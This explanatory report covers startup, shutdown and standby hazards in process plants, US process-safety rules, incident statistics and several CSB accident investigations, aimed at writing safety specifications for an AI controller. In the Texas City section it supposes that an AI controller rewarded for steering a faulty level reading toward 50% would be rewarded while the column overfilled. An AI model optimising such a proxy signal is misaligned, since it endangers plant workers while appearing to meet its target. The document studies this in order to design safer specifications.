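# Startups, shutdowns and other transitions in process plants: specifying their hazards for an AI controller

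## Startups, shutdowns and the limits written for normal running

A process plant turns raw materials into products by sending liquids and gases through vessels, heaters, pumps and pipes. Examples include refineries and factories that make ammonia, plastics and pesticides. Most large plants run continuously, with feed entering and product leaving day and night, and the control-room crew spends nearly all its time keeping conditions steady. But the plant still has to reach that steady state and eventually leave it. Engineers call any change from one operating state to another, such as a startup or shutdown, a transient operation.

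Serious accidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other transitions more often than the few hours these take would suggest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned plant owners in *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) that startup is "a particularly vulnerable time". This is partly because the numerical limits engineers use to define safe operation are mostly meant for a plant that is already running.

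### One column and its states

A distillation column is enough to show the problem. It is a tall upright vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Feed enters partway up. A steam heater at the base boils the liquid there; the lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top, while the heavier ones collect at the bottom and leave through an outlet valve. Take a column 30 metres tall and 3 metres across, with a feed of 50 cubic metres an hour. (The figures for this column are illustrative.) If $V$ is the volume of liquid inside, $F$ the feed, $B$ the flow through the bottom outlet and $D$ the flow leaving at the top, counted as liquid, then roughly

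$$\frac{dV}{dt} = F - B - D.$$

In steady running the right-hand side is close to zero. As much leaves as enters, and temperatures, pressures and levels barely move.

In its digest of startup and shutdown incidents, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines a startup as a planned series of steps from an idle state to normal operation, and a shutdown as the reverse sequence. Starting up the column means driving out the air with nitrogen, letting in feed with the outlet closed until liquid covers the heater, opening the steam gradually, and then opening the outlets and raising the feed to its full rate. A planned shutdown means stopping the feed and the heat, then draining and cooling the vessel.

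An emergency shutdown skips most of that. An operator or an automatic system closes the feed and steam valves at once, whatever state the column is in, and hot liquid stays inside. Restarting from there differs from a first startup because the column is neither empty nor cold, and its contents may have changed while they sat. During standby, the column makes nothing, but the crew keeps it ready to run and may leave material in it.

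Equipment on standby can still be dangerous. In October 2002, a 145-foot column at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded after five weeks out of use, injuring three workers. People at the site believed the column was isolated. According to CSB, it still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the liquid until it decomposed in a runaway reaction. CSB advises continuing to monitor pressure and temperature in equipment on standby, and writing down when such equipment should be emptied.

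Continuous plants avoid all this by rarely stopping. A stop interrupts production, and each cycle of cooling and heating strains the metal, so owners commonly postpone inspection and repair until a turnaround, a planned outage that may come only once in several years. A column that runs for four years and takes two days to start spends about 0.14% of that time starting, and an operator can work there for three years without ever doing a startup.

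### Limits, alarms, permissives and interlocks

Safe operating limits are the highest and lowest values of pressure, temperature, level, flow or composition beyond which the plant counts as unsafe. For the column in normal running they might look like this:

| Measured variable | Lower limit | Upper limit | Column at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom level (% of instrument range) | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Bottom temperature (°C) | 140 | 160 | 20 |
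| Pressure (bar, absolute) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Feed (m³/h) | 35 | 60 | 0 |
| Bottom outlet flow (m³/h) | 15 | 35 | 0 |

Too much pressure can burst a vessel and too much liquid floods it, so both have upper limits. The temperature at the bottom and the liquid level also have lower limits. If the bottom runs too cool, light flammable material stays in the liquid and flows out through the bottom valve to a tank not designed to hold it. If the level drops too far, vapour can escape through the same valve.

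Alarms, permissives and interlocks all use such limits. An alarm alerts the operator that a reading is near or past a limit, and the operator decides how to respond. A permissive is a condition that must hold before a step can begin. For example, the steam valve will not open until the level has reached 40%. An interlock is automatic logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition occurs, such as closing the steam valve if the pressure passes 2.5 bar. The logic checks a permissive just before a step begins, but it keeps checking the condition for a shutdown interlock afterwards.

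Put the readings at time $t$ into a list $x(t) = (x_1(t), \dots, x_n(t))$, and give each one a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The steady-state envelope is then the box

$$E = \{\, x : l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i \,\},$$

together with the rule that $x(t)$ must lie in $E$ at every moment, whatever the plant is doing. A condition of this kind, one that must always be true, is an invariant. It has real attractions. Anyone can check it from a single set of readings, and it needs no knowledge of how the plant got there.

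### What filling and heating do to the limits

The first difficulty is that all five readings are below their lower limits when the plant is at rest, as the last column of the table shows. Every startup therefore begins outside $E$, so a controller required never to be outside $E$ has failed before it operates a valve.

Plants deal with this by switching off interlocks. Suppose one interlock closes the steam valve when the level falls below 20%, and another stops the outlet pump. An empty column would trip both, so the logic needs a startup override, perhaps one that ignores low level until the reading first passes 30% and then arms the interlocks permanently. That override ends by design, but a bypass that someone sets by hand during a difficult night may have no defined end. CSB advises that crews must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting during startups and shutdowns.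 Alarms have a milder version of the same problem. When the alarms for low level, low temperature, low pressure and low flow are all sounding because the column is cold and empty, one more doesn't tell the operator much.

The level reading can mislead even when it is inside its range. Suppose the instrument covers only the stretch from 1 to 3 metres above the base, which is enough for normal running. With the outlet closed and no boiling, the liquid rises about 7 metres an hour (ignoring the trays and other internals). The reading sits at 0% for eight or nine minutes, crosses the whole normal band in about seven, and reaches 100% after some 25 minutes. If nobody opens the outlet, it then stays at 100% for nearly four hours while the liquid climbs the remaining 27 metres. The reading passes the upper limit of 70% early on, and from then on a reading above the limit does not show whether the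 column is slightly overfull or about to spill out of the top.

Temperature also distorts the reading. Many level instruments in effect weigh the liquid, and technicians calibrate them for its density at operating temperature. If the liquid weighs 650 kilograms per cubic metre at that temperature and 800 when cold, a column filled with cold liquid to the middle of the instrument's range shows about 62%.

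A running total of the cubic metres that have gone in, less those that have come out, would catch the overfilling. This total depends on the history of the startup, so a reading from a single moment can't replace it. Heating also has to be tracked over time. An upper limit of 160 °C permits a rise from 20 to 150 °C in ten minutes or in ten hours, and the difference may greatly affect the metal and the boiling liquid. In Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* (2024), the process-safety engineer Trish Kerin treats an abnormal rate of rise as an early sign of trouble, visible while the reading is still within bounds. Rules about order, rate and elapsed time need more than upper and lower limits on each reading. One candidate is temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen before, after or within a certain time of something else.

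Some startup hazards do not appear in the table. For example, air in the column is a serious hazard when flammable feed is about to enter. There should be no air in the column during steady running, so limits written for steady running may not include one for oxygen.

Widening the limits to cover the whole startup, with level from 0 to 100%, temperature from 20 to 160 °C, and so on, would also allow dangerous states. The wider limits include the cold empty column and the hot full one, but also the hot empty one, with steam on the heater and no liquid over it. Limits set separately for each variable cannot exclude a combination of values, and startup hazards are often combinations.

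### What US rules ask for

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates the safety of workers in these plants through 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. It applies to processes holding listed chemicals above set quantities, and generally to those with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or of liquid with a low flashpoint. Paragraph (f) requires written operating procedures with steps for seven operating phases:

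- initial startup
- normal operations
- temporary operations
- emergency shutdown, including the conditions that require it and its assignment to qualified operators
- emergency operations
- normal shutdown
- startup following a turnaround, or after an emergency shutdown

So the law recognises transitions, at least in procedures. Paragraph (d) requires the employer to record "safe upper and lower limits" for such items as temperatures, pressures, flows or compositions (level is not among the examples), and this is the legal basis for the steady-state envelope. Paragraph (f) also requires operating limits, along with the consequences of leaving them and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Neither paragraph calls for a separate set of limits for each phase. Read literally, they would let an employer write seven sets of steps and only one set of limits. The paragraph on process hazard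 analysis, the formal study of what could go wrong, also does not list the phases among the things the study must address.

The list also omits standby, unless it counts as a temporary operation, and startup after an ordinary shutdown that was not a turnaround. The standard requires a pre-startup safety review only for new or significantly modified facilities, so restarting an unmodified column after a routine stop does not trigger one.

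OSHA's guidance goes further than the rule. Appendix C to the standard, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, states that when starting up and shutting down, "different parameters will be required from those of normal operation". It recommends that operating instructions make the distinction clear, with allowances for heating up, and describe the proper method of raising the temperature. Nothing else in the US text comes closer to setting limits by operating mode, and employers need not follow it. The appendix uses "routine" and "nonroutine" to describe human actions, maintenance tasks and work permits, not plant modes.

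In a later passage of the appendix, OSHA advises that any operation outside the established parameters requires approval under a written management-of-change procedure, meaning a documented review before anyone alters equipment, materials or conditions. If the only established parameters are those for normal running, every startup is outside them and needs a review. Nobody runs a plant that way, so the sensible solution is to establish parameters for the startup itself.

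EPA's parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, covers accidental releases under the Clean Air Act. As of 5 June 2026, eCFR's *§ 68.69 Operating procedures* listed the same seven phases. A shorter companion provision, eCFR's *§ 68.52 Operating procedures*, names startup after a normal shutdown, which OSHA's rule does not name, as well as startup after an emergency or a major change.

EPA amended these rules in 2017, repealed part of the amendments in 2019, restored many of them in 2024, and gave notice of a further reconsideration in March 2025, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). It published the resulting proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), on 24 February 2026. The proposal covers topics from third-party audits to power loss, but not the operating phases. The proposed change most relevant to startups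 is probably the removal of the 2024 requirements on stop-work authority, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). In August, the firm expected a final rule late in 2026 and advised plants to comply with the existing text until then.

A plant's procedures can cover every phase and still be inadequate. In June 2013, a column's heater ruptured at the Williams Geismar olefins plant in Louisiana, and two people died. EPA reports that the procedures were generic and did not identify the specific valves, equipment or order of steps needed to bring the spare heater into service safely.

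### Where an AI controller comes in

Kerin suggests using AI to spot an abnormal rate of rise sooner than a person could, which would leave the decision with the operator. An AI controller, meaning software with learned behaviour that itself chooses setpoints, actions or procedure steps, needs a stricter account of what it may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes building such an account from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The quickest way to get a specification for the column would be to copy the table of limits. A proof about that table would most naturally show that a column that begins inside $E$ stays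 inside $E$. Because a startup begins outside $E$, even a sound proof of this kind would cover no part of it until the controller had already brought the column to normal running.

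## How much of the risk falls in startups and shutdowns

When a proof leaves out two days in four years, how much that matters depends on how many accidents happen in those two days. Published estimates of the share of incidents that occur during startups, shutdowns and similar periods range from about 8% to about 75%. Much of the spread comes from what each author counted, especially whether they included maintenance.

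### Where "five times" and "50 percent" come from

CSB's digest of startup and shutdown incidents states that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operations. It cites a 1995 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored body. The handbook's source was a 1992 list of large property losses from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, so the accidents behind the figure are all more than thirty years old. The list selects accidents by the cost of the damage, so it would probably omit one that killed several people but damaged little property. It also doesn't give operating hours, so someone must have estimated how long plants spend starting up, but CSB does not include that estimate.

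CSB also says that 50 percent of process safety incidents occur during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. It attributes this figure to "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry", but the footnote cites *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article in which two ExxonMobil engineers, Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim, explain a method for reviewing procedures. They cite three papers that I. M. Duguid published in 1998 on past incidents in the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries, and did not count incidents themselves. The data are therefore at least twelve years older than CSB's description suggests, and they cover more than refining.

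Ostrowski and Keim also use "transient" more broadly than most readers of the digest would guess. Their planned transient operations include startups and shutdowns, but also running with a major pump out of service, testing a critical device and processing an unusual feedstock. Their unplanned ones include a runaway reaction, an operator's response to a critical alarm and a loss of containment, meaning an escape of material from the equipment. Including loss of containment makes the count partly circular, since a pipe that bursts during steady running could then count as a transient incident simply because it burst. It is unclear from the article whether Duguid sorted his cases this way, but the 50% can't be taken as the share for startups and shutdowns alone.

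The article is also inconsistent about the figure, which is "50+%" of process safety incidents near the start and "50+%" of medium- and higher-risk ones at the end. A plant has many more small incidents than large ones, so the two shares could be quite different.

### Counts that include maintenance

The highest figures come from Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells hazard reviews and training. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, listed 47 major accidents from 1987 to 2010 and classed 31 (66%) as non-routine. They also report a poll in which more than 50 of the firm's clients said that 70% of their moderate and major accidents happened in non-routine modes. They give a share of 60 to 75% for 1970 to 1989, citing a 1989 paper by B. Rasmussen. From these shares they conclude that a major accident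 is 30 to 50 times more likely during startup, shutdown or online maintenance (repair work on a running plant).

The firm has a commercial interest in a high number. But Bridges and Clark print the mode they assigned to every accident, which most of the other sources don't do, and anyone can regroup the list:

| Mode assigned by Bridges and Clark | Accidents | Share of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup or shutdown | 15 | 32% |
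| Maintenance, online or in a turnaround | 11 | 23% |
| Other non-routine work, such as unusual batch steps or cleaning | 5 | 11% |
| Normal operation | 16 | 34% |

Startups and shutdowns are therefore about a third of the list, and the 66% depends on adding maintenance and cleaning to them.

Some of these accidents could be classified differently. Bridges and Clark class the 2002 explosion at First Chemical in Pascagoula as normal operation, although the column had been out of use for five weeks. CSB included it in a digest about startups and shutdowns. The same digest covers the 2001 accident at BP Amoco's plant in Augusta, Georgia, which Bridges and Clark class as online maintenance. Workers there were opening a vessel 12 hours after an attempted startup. Counting both accidents as startups or shutdowns would raise that category's share from 32% to 36%.

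Bridges and Clark call the list a random selection but do not explain how they drew it. The death counts are even harder to generalise from than the accident counts. The 15 startup and shutdown accidents account for 231 of the 424 deaths in the list, or 54%, but 167 of those people died on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988. Without Piper Alpha, the share is 25%.

The abstract of *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, a 2013 conference paper, puts approximately 65% of incidents in "startup/shutdown operations" alone. It gives no source beyond "statistics show". The figure is close to Bridges and Clark's 66%, and may have come from it through papers that left out the mention of maintenance, but the abstract doesn't give enough information to tell.

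### Counts that come out lower

CSB also published a much smaller figure in *After Katrina* (2005), a two-page safety bulletin issued that September as Gulf Coast plants prepared to restart after the hurricane. Of the 38 significant incidents CSB had investigated since 1998, three (8%) had occurred during the startup of continuous process equipment. CSB mentions other incidents during the startup of batch processes and during maintenance after a power outage, but does not include them in the three or say how many there were. A share for all startups and shutdowns would be higher.

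These three accidents killed 22 people and injured more than 170. Fifteen of the deaths were in the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery. One reason startups can be so deadly may be that they draw people towards the equipment. The CSB advised plants to move nonessential staff, including anyone in trailers, away from units that were starting up.

*Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* (2022) covers 100 significant incidents in seven industries and places 75% of them in routine operation and 22% in maintenance. These figures don't necessarily contradict the high estimates, because the study sorts incidents by the stage of a plant's life, from early stages through operation and maintenance to decommissioning. This scheme has no obvious category for ordinary startups, so accidents during them may well be counted in the 75%. According to the abstract, the vast majority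 of the maintenance incidents took place during shutdown and startup stages. The study therefore supports a figure of up to 22% for maintenance incidents around shutdowns and startups, but it doesn't show how many other startup accidents were counted as routine.

### From a share to a rate

A share of incidents shows how dangerous a period is only when set beside the time the plant spends in it. Suppose a group of plants has $N$ incidents in $H$ hours, with a fraction $s$ of the incidents and a fraction $t$ of the hours falling in transitions. The incident rate in transitions is $sN/(tH)$ and the rate the rest of the time is $(1-s)N/((1-t)H)$. Dividing one by the other cancels $N$ and $H$ and leaves the rate ratio

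$$R = \frac{s/t}{(1-s)/(1-t)}.$$

With 50% of incidents in 10% of the time, $s/t$ is 5 and $(1-s)/(1-t)$ is about 0.56, so $R$ is 9. An hour of transition is then nine times as dangerous as an hour of anything else. The ratio $s/t$ is lower than $R$ because it compares transitions with the plant's average hour, which includes the transitions themselves.

Only two of the sources offer a value for $t$. Chemical Processing has "less than 10%" and Bridges and Clark have 5% or less. Borrowing the 5% for the others gives these ratios:

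| Source | What it counts | $s$ | $t$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges and Clark | All non-routine modes, with maintenance | 66% | 5% | 37 |
| *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* | Startup and shutdown, no source given | 65% | 5% | 35 |
| Chemical Processing | Infrequent, abnormal and emergency operations | 50% | 10% | 9 |
| Bridges and Clark, regrouped | Startup and shutdown only | 32% | 5% | 9 |
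| *Reckless Operation and Maintenance in the Process Industry* | Everything outside routine operation | 25% | 5% | 6 |
| CSB, 2005 bulletin | Startup of continuous equipment | 8% | 5% | 1.6 |

The 5% is the least reliable number in the table. Bridges and Clark describe it as the part of the year for which most continuous processes are shut down. A plant that is down for two weeks may spend only two days of them moving between states, so the time in startup and shutdown is probably well below 5%. Eight of the 31 non-routine accidents happened during online maintenance, which is done while the plant is running and so isn't in the 5%. The 37 was therefore calculated by dividing accidents by hours that don't cover all of them. Five of the 47 accidents happened in batch operations, where a plant starts and stops with every batch and a figure for continuous plants does not apply.

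Small changes in $t$ change $R$ a lot. For the 15 startups and shutdowns in the regrouped list, $R$ is 4 if transitions take 10% of the time, 9 at 5%, and 46 at 1%. If a column ran for four years and took two days to start, and half its incidents happened during startup, $R$ would be about 730.

The formula also shows that two claims in the digest are hard to reconcile. CSB attributes to CCPS both the "five times" and the claim that a majority of incidents occur during startup, which it calls a small part of a plant's operating life. If $R$ is 5, $s$ exceeds one half only when $t$ exceeds one sixth, and no continuous plant spends two months of every year starting up. Perhaps CCPS meant five times as many incidents, not five times the rate. The claims would then be consistent, but the share would be 83%, higher than in any other source here.

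### A count from recent US incidents

Most of these figures are based on accidents before 2011. Since March 2020, US plants have had to report to CSB any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. CSB published short accounts of 94 of these events in four volumes between January 2025 and February 2026. It does not sort them by operating phase, so the classification below is this report's own. It covers 58 of the 94: the first 15 incidents in volume 1 of CSB's *Incident Reports* (2025), all 30 in the third volume (2025) and all 13 in the fourth (2026).

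An incident counts as startup or shutdown if workers were bringing a unit or piece of equipment into or out of service, including preparatory steps such as purging it with nitrogen. Maintenance covers repair, cleaning and preparation for a turnaround, whether or not the unit was running. Transfers are jobs such as loading a truck or railcar, or changing a chemical container. Normal running includes storage, sampling and upsets in a unit that was otherwise on line.

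| Phase | Volume 1 (part) | Volume 3 | Volume 4 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup or shutdown | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 | 21% |
| Maintenance and cleaning | 6 | 10 | 7 | 23 | 40% |
| Transfers | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 17% |
| Normal running and storage | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 21% |
| Work on an oil or gas well | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2% |

Without maintenance, the share is 21%, lower than Bridges and Clark's 32%. With maintenance added, it rises to 60%, not far from their figures. In both the newer cases and the older list, most incidents happen outside normal running, but well under half happen in startups and shutdowns.

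If startups and shutdowns take up 5% of the time, 12 incidents out of 58 make their incident rate 5 times the rate for everything else. The agreement with CSB's "five times" is a coincidence, since the 5% is a guess. The ratio also depends on what startups and shutdowns are compared with. The other 46 incidents include some during maintenance and truck loading. Only 12 happened during normal running, and comparing startups and shutdowns with those alone, on the same split of the hours, raises the ratio to 19. If the 58 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of incidents in startups and shutdowns would run from about 12% to 33%, and the ratio of 5 would have a range of about 3 to 9.

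Several of the twelve accidents could be classified differently. Six happened while whole units or production lines were restarting, among them an ammonia plant, a hydrocracker (a refinery unit that breaks up heavy oil) and a paper machine. Three more happened while crews prepared a unit for startup, and two involved a single compressor or water line. The only shutdown was at Suncor's refinery in Colorado, where ice damaged a valve during a partial shutdown in severe cold. The cold seems to have mattered more than the shutdown. Counting only the six restarts lowers the share to 10%. Adding to the twelve two accidents that occurred while crews prepared equipment for a turnaround, which one could call the end of a shutdown, raises it to 24%.

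The timing of an incident also doesn't establish its cause. At the ammonia plant, a pipe failed during startup because years of heat and stress had weakened a weld. At a plastics plant in Indiana, a nitric acid pump exploded during a restart after acid had degraded its lining over many months. Either might have failed during normal running, though startup may have triggered the failures. Conversely, the count classes a fire at a Louisiana refinery as normal running, though it happened six days after workers installed a valve with the wrong seals during an outage.

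In five of the eleven startups, a valve was in the wrong position. In four of these, crews had left open a valve that should have been closed, and in the fifth a closed valve blocked the flow through a machine. The written startup procedure lacked the relevant steps or did not exist in three of the five. These are the cases that a specification for startups could most plausibly have caught, but it would have done little about the weakened weld.

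The severity figures are surprising given the 2005 bulletin. None of the six deaths in the 58 incidents happened during a startup or shutdown. Five happened during maintenance or cleaning, and one while a truck was being unloaded. Startups and shutdowns account for about $240 million of the $3.3 billion in property damage, or about 7%. The two largest losses, each above $900 million, came from a corroded pipe during normal operation and from workers opening the wrong joint before a turnaround. The death figures are weak evidence that startups have become safer, because a single accident on the scale of Texas City would reverse them.

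### How the choice of cases changes the answer

None of these lists is a random sample of accidents. CSB received nearly 500 reports from 43 states in the five years to March 2025 (AIHA, 2025), and the 94 published accounts are fewer than a fifth of that. CSB (2025) announced the series without saying how it chose which accidents to include. The set may well underrepresent the worst accidents, because the accounts rely mostly on the companies' own investigations and CSB tends to investigate the worst accidents itself.

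The effect of such choices can be worked out exactly. Suppose a startup accident has probability $a$ of getting onto a list and any other accident has probability $b$. The odds of startup in the list are then

$$\frac{s_{\text{list}}}{1-s_{\text{list}}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s},$$

and the rate ratio is too high by the same factor $a/b$. If startups really account for 20% of accidents, but investigators are three times as likely to take one up, the list will show 43%. At 5% of the time, the apparent ratio is 14 when the true one is a little under 5.

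The way accidents are selected can raise or lower the factor. An investigator looking for lessons about procedures may prefer startups, where procedures matter most. An insurer's list favours accidents that destroy expensive equipment, and the $930 million pipe failure would rank near the top. CSB's reporting rule covers any serious injury, which brings in many accidents to people working directly on equipment. It counts a worker scalded while changing a filter, but not a startup that overpressured a vessel without hurting anyone or causing much damage. This is probably one reason maintenance and transfers make up more than half of the 58.

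Larger incident collections could improve these figures. The EU keeps a database of major accidents called eMARS, and France has one called ARIA. Trade bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute and the oil and gas producers' association IOGP gather incident data from their members, and Marsh still publishes its loss reports. The figures above do not draw on any of these current sources, so counting the incidents in them by operating mode would be a useful check. That count would give only $s$, and $t$ would still have to come from plants.

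### Counting startups as well as hours

Hours alone are not enough to estimate the risk either. Suppose two similar plants each spend 48 hours a year starting up, one in a single startup and the other in twelve short ones. They have the same $t$, but the second plant admits feed, lights heaters and lines up valves twelve times as often. If the danger lies mainly in those steps, its yearly risk from startups is about twelve times as high. The incident rate per hour can also fall without the plant becoming safer. If a crew takes 96 hours over a startup instead of 48 and the chance of an accident stays the same, the rate halves.

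The more useful number is the chance of an incident per startup, $p$. If a plant makes $n$ startups a year and runs normally for $h$ hours with an incident rate of $r$ per hour, the incidents to expect from both in a year are

$$rh + pn.$$

To estimate $p$ one needs the number of startups that went well, which accident reports almost never include. A rare exception shows how far intuition can be off. When a heat exchanger at CITGO's refinery in Louisiana leaked hydrogen during a startup in January 2023, CSB recorded that it had gone through 43 thermal cycles since its assembly in 2013. That is more than four a year, on equipment in an industry that plans its major outages years apart. (Some of the cycles may have been partial.)

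Until plants publish such counts, the ratios give only a rough conversion. A startup that lasts $d$ hours carries about as much risk as $Rd$ hours of everything else the plant does. A two-day startup is therefore equivalent to about three days of other operation using the 1.6 from CSB's 2005 count, ten days using the 5 from the recent incidents, and 74 days using Bridges and Clark's 37. The difference matters when deciding whether a controller should shut a unit down as a precaution, because each shutdown commits the plant to another startup. Monthly precautionary shutdowns would add about a tenth to the plant's yearly risk if each startup counts as three days, and would more than triple it if each counts as 74.

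## What investigators found in seven startup and shutdown accidents

Unlike an estimate of the risk per startup, following individual accidents from one plant state to the next can help show which steps are dangerous and what a safety specification could do about them. The important questions in each case are whether a fixed limit existed, whether the plant crossed it, whether anyone could see that happening, and what rule would have stopped the sequence.

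All seven accidents happened in the United States between 2001 and 2022. They involved a failed startup, a column on standby, three restarts after maintenance, a unit on hold and a planned shutdown. They aren't a random sample, so they can show how transitions go wrong but not how often each kind of mistake occurs.

### A column that filled for three hours

Texas City is by far the best documented of the seven. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery there killed 15 people and injured 180 after a crew overfilled a distillation column. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the startup from control-system records, interviews and later calculations of the true liquid level.

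The 170-foot column separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy product. Its level instrument covered only the range from about 4 to 9 feet above the bottom.

The night shift began filling the column at 2:15 a.m. The high-level alarm sounded at 3:09, when the reading reached 72%, and stayed on until the explosion. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at about 78% but never did. The operator kept filling the column until the reading reached 99%, although the written procedure specified 50%, and then stopped the startup so that the day shift could finish it. The procedure had no steps for pausing a startup. The night shift's logbook note ("Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with") did not give the level.

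In the morning, crew members misunderstood each other about where to send the products. The operator at the control board believed he should not send heavy product to storage, so he closed the outlet valve at the bottom of the column. Feed resumed at 9:51, and the crew lit the first two furnace burners four minutes later. For the next three hours, feed entered the column at about 20,000 barrels a day and almost nothing flowed out.

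| Time | Instrument reading | Level the reading implied (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the night filling | 99% | 9.0 | 13 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 | 158 |

The level reading fell while the column filled. The instrument in effect weighed the liquid between its two connections, so once liquid covered both, adding more feed didn't change the reading. Heating made the liquid less dense, which lowered the reading. The board operator expected the level to drop as the column warmed up, so the trend looked normal to him. An AI controller rewarded for bringing the reading back towards 50% would have been rewarded as it fell.

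At 12:41 p.m. the pressure reached 33 psi above atmospheric, just over the alarm setting of 32. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier startups, and opened a vent. A minute later they reduced the heat, and the board operator began to open the outlet valve. Heavy product finally started to flow at 12:59.

This made things worse for a few minutes, because the hot liquid leaving the column passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, and the upper part of the column heated up quickly. By 1:04 the amount of material in the column was falling, but the liquid level kept rising because the liquid was expanding and filling with vapour bubbles. At 1:14 it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to three relief valves 148 feet below. The weight of liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves to 63 psi, and all three opened. About 51,900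 gallons flowed through them in six minutes, towards a drum whose stack was open to the air. The resulting vapour cloud ignited at 1:20.

BP had documented only one safe operating limit for this column, a maximum pressure of 70 psi. That figure was out of date, because the company had lowered the maximum allowable pressure to 40 psi in 2003. The pressure reached 63 psi, so a monitor using the documented limit would have reported no violation before the explosion. None of the unit's three distillation columns had an upper limit for level, even though one of the others had overfilled in 1994 and released a large amount of vapour.

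The level reading passed the 72% alarm setting ten hours before the explosion. If BP had made that setting a formal limit, it would have flagged this startup, but also most of the startups that ended safely. CSB examined the records of 19 startups over five years, including this one. The level went above the instrument's range in 15 of them, and the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total. Operators ran the level high on purpose because it swung widely during startup, and if the bottom of the column ran dry, the furnace would lose its flow and could be damaged. The written 50% level left them too little margin for those swings, and nobody had revised it.

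A more useful rule would stop the feed after a set time unless product is leaving the column, whatever the level reading. This rule would have worked even with that morning's faulty instruments. The outlet flow meter wrongly showed about 4,100 barrels a day with the valve closed, but that was only a fifth of the feed rate. The operator could have seen the mismatch, though not easily, because the control system showed feed and product on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

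### Material left behind at Augusta and Pascagoula

The Texas City column filled within a few hours while people watched it, but at two other plants the danger developed in equipment that nobody was running.

The accident at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, began with a failed startup on 12–13 March 2001. According to CSB's *Safety Digest*, equipment downstream of the reactor had mechanical problems, and the crew diverted an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic from the reactor to a waste vessel called the polymer catch tank. The plastic kept decomposing there and gave off gas, which made it foam up into the connecting pipes. The foam solidified and plugged the entrance to the vent line, trapping the gas. Twelve hours after the attempted startup, workers began to open a cover on the tank. The cover blew off, and the hot plastic killed three of them.

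The tank was meant for startups, shutdowns and breakdowns, so limits written for steady running would hardly have covered it. CSB found that the plant's safety information did not adequately describe the tank's design basis or how it was meant to work. Without this, nobody could be confident how much waste the tank could safely hold. The pressure was also hard to infer, because workers would normally expect a vented tank to be at atmospheric pressure.

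Two rules could have interrupted the sequence. The first would limit the total amount diverted to the tank in any one startup attempt and require the crew to stop the reactor at that limit. The second would forbid opening the tank without positive proof that it was depressurized. That proof would have to be independent of the vent line, and ideally of any other narrow connection that the same foam could plug. CSB recommends something close to the second rule: workers who can't verify that equipment is depressurized should stop and refer the decision to higher management.

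The danger grew more slowly at First Chemical in Pascagoula in 2002. A column sat on standby for five weeks, with no feed and no product, while leaking steam heated the mononitrotoluene left inside. According to the CSB, the hot liquid began to decompose into unstable chemicals in the days before the explosion.

An upper temperature limit for normal distillation would probably not have been enough, because a temperature that is harmless in a running column can be dangerous in an idle one. A running column has to be hot, but liquid passes through it fairly quickly. If liquid normally stays for two hours (an illustrative figure), five weeks is 420 times as long. At the same temperature, a slow decomposition reaction would break down roughly 420 times as much material in that time, even before its own heat began to speed it up.

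During standby, the controller would need to keep reading the temperature and empty the column if the temperature rises above a standby limit or the standby lasts longer than a stated period. This rule would have worked whether the heat came from a leaking valve or another source. CSB also advises plants not to rely on a single closed valve for isolation. Crews can instead close two valves and open a drain between them, insert a solid plate or disconnect the pipe.

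### Restarts after changes at Institute and Garyville

In August 2008, Bayer CropScience was restarting a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after a long outage. The company had replaced the unit's control system and a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel called the residue treater. During the restart, a runaway reaction caused the new vessel to explode, killing two people. CSB found that Bayer had not applied its usual pre-startup safety review to the control-system project, had not tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart, and had not trained operators adequately on the new system.

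If nobody has calibrated the instruments, a reading within the table's fixed limits is weak evidence that the plant is within them. A pressure or temperature limit might still have tripped once the reaction was running away, but by then there may have been little time to act.

The appropriate rule is a permissive that keeps reactive material out of the unit until the crew has tested each instrument and control function and recorded the results. This would have stopped the restart at an early step. It is less certain that the tests would have exposed whatever set off the reaction, but they would at least have given the operators some practice with the new controls before the chemicals arrived. Introducing an AI controller, or a new version of one, would be the same kind of change to the controls.

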